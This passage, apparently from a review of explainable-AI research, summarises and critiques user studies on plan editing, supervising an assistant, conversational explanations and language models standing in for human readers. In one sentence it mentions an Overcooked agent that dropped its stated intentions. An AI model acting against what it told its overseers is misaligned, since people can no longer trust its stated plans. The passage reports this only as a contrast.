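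Editing lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already good, and success at setting alarms fell from about 92% to 78%. Correcting the assistant's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from about 5% to just over 22%, so most people still missed the error.

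Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly improved the results or made people better at judging when to trust the assistant. Both kinds made people less confident and increased the effort or strain they reported. Even so, more than 80% of the written comments were positive. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The trust results are a little less alarming than they seem. He and colleagues count trusting the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan was imperfect, but the assistant usually paid the bill correctly anyway. Every group saw the plans, so the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. A more capable assistant might also have carried out both currency transactions from a single step.

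This assistant followed its plan in order, unlike the Overcooked agent that dropped its stated intentions. But the plan did not specify how each step would become an action, and the trip went wrong when the assistant turned steps into actions. The researchers suggest showing the predicted action next to each step while people edit the plan. The plan would then be more like a forecast, which people could check against their request.

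### Asking follow-up questions

A language model can also answer questions, so people can ask for the information they lack. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a simpler interface in a sequential planning task. The explanations covered which plans are possible, rather than an agent's policy.

Participants planned a family's afternoon with 19 goals that could not all fit, each worth a number of points. For instance, if a sports match worth 3 points clashes with cooking dinner, worth 2, and shopping is worth 1, the best choice is the match and shopping. A planning program worked out which goals conflicted and what people would have to give up to achieve another goal. One group of 65 people chose questions from a menu and got answers from templates. The other group of 66 could ask questions in their own words or pick suggested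 ones, and a language model turned the program's findings into conversational answers.

This division of labour is sensible because the language model doesn't have to work out the conflicts itself. The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the program's findings were accurate.

People rated the conversational explanations as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. But the plans made with these explanations averaged 20.8 out of a possible 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the template group, and the difference was not significant. Fouilhé and colleagues later refer to evidence of better performance, but these scores don't support that claim. They also report that people who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), with no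 such relation in the template group. This could mean that the answers helped those who used them, or that better planners asked more questions.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit in an experiment with 42 people. Participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or wind speed, affected the model's predictions. One group could ask a language model about the graphs, and the other had a fixed set of questions and answers. After 16 practice cases, everyone made new predictions without this help.

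| | Conversation | Fixed answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | Model alone: 120.6 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | Guessing: 20% |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | Guessing: 17% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. The researchers also asked about trust, satisfaction and mental load, but left those results for a later paper, so it is unknown whether people enjoyed the conversation more.

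Kruschel and colleagues seem too confident in doubting that a much larger sample would change the result. Based on the reported test, conversation could have done anything from lowering scores on how the model works by about 9 percentage points to raising them by about 15. Participants also made only modest use of the conversational help. The model makes single predictions, so nobody had to ask why an earlier action had led to a later problem. Follow-up questions might be more valuable for sequential decisions.

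### Language models as substitute readers

Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers use a language model in place of human readers. Hong and Roth tested both. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, but only 2 for people.

Much of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to guess every time, but the language models could decline to answer, which counted as wrong. In one set of questions that added background facts, the weaker model's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, mainly because the explanations led it to answer more often. The share of questions it attempted rose from 67% to 95%, while its accuracy on those it attempted fell slightly, from 89% to 86%. On the questions that people also answered, the language model and the human gave the same prediction only about 60% of the time,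 not much more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

A language model that stands in for human readers may also know things that people don't. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task was to tell whether a human or an AI had written a text. A language model that read ordinary AI-written explanations reached 76.4% accuracy, while people stayed close to chance. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that the language model could already recognise AI-written text. With explanations from a model trained on people's decisions, human accuracy reached an estimated 63.8%, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the text. The same approach might work for policy explanations, with people's predictions of an agent's actions as the training data.
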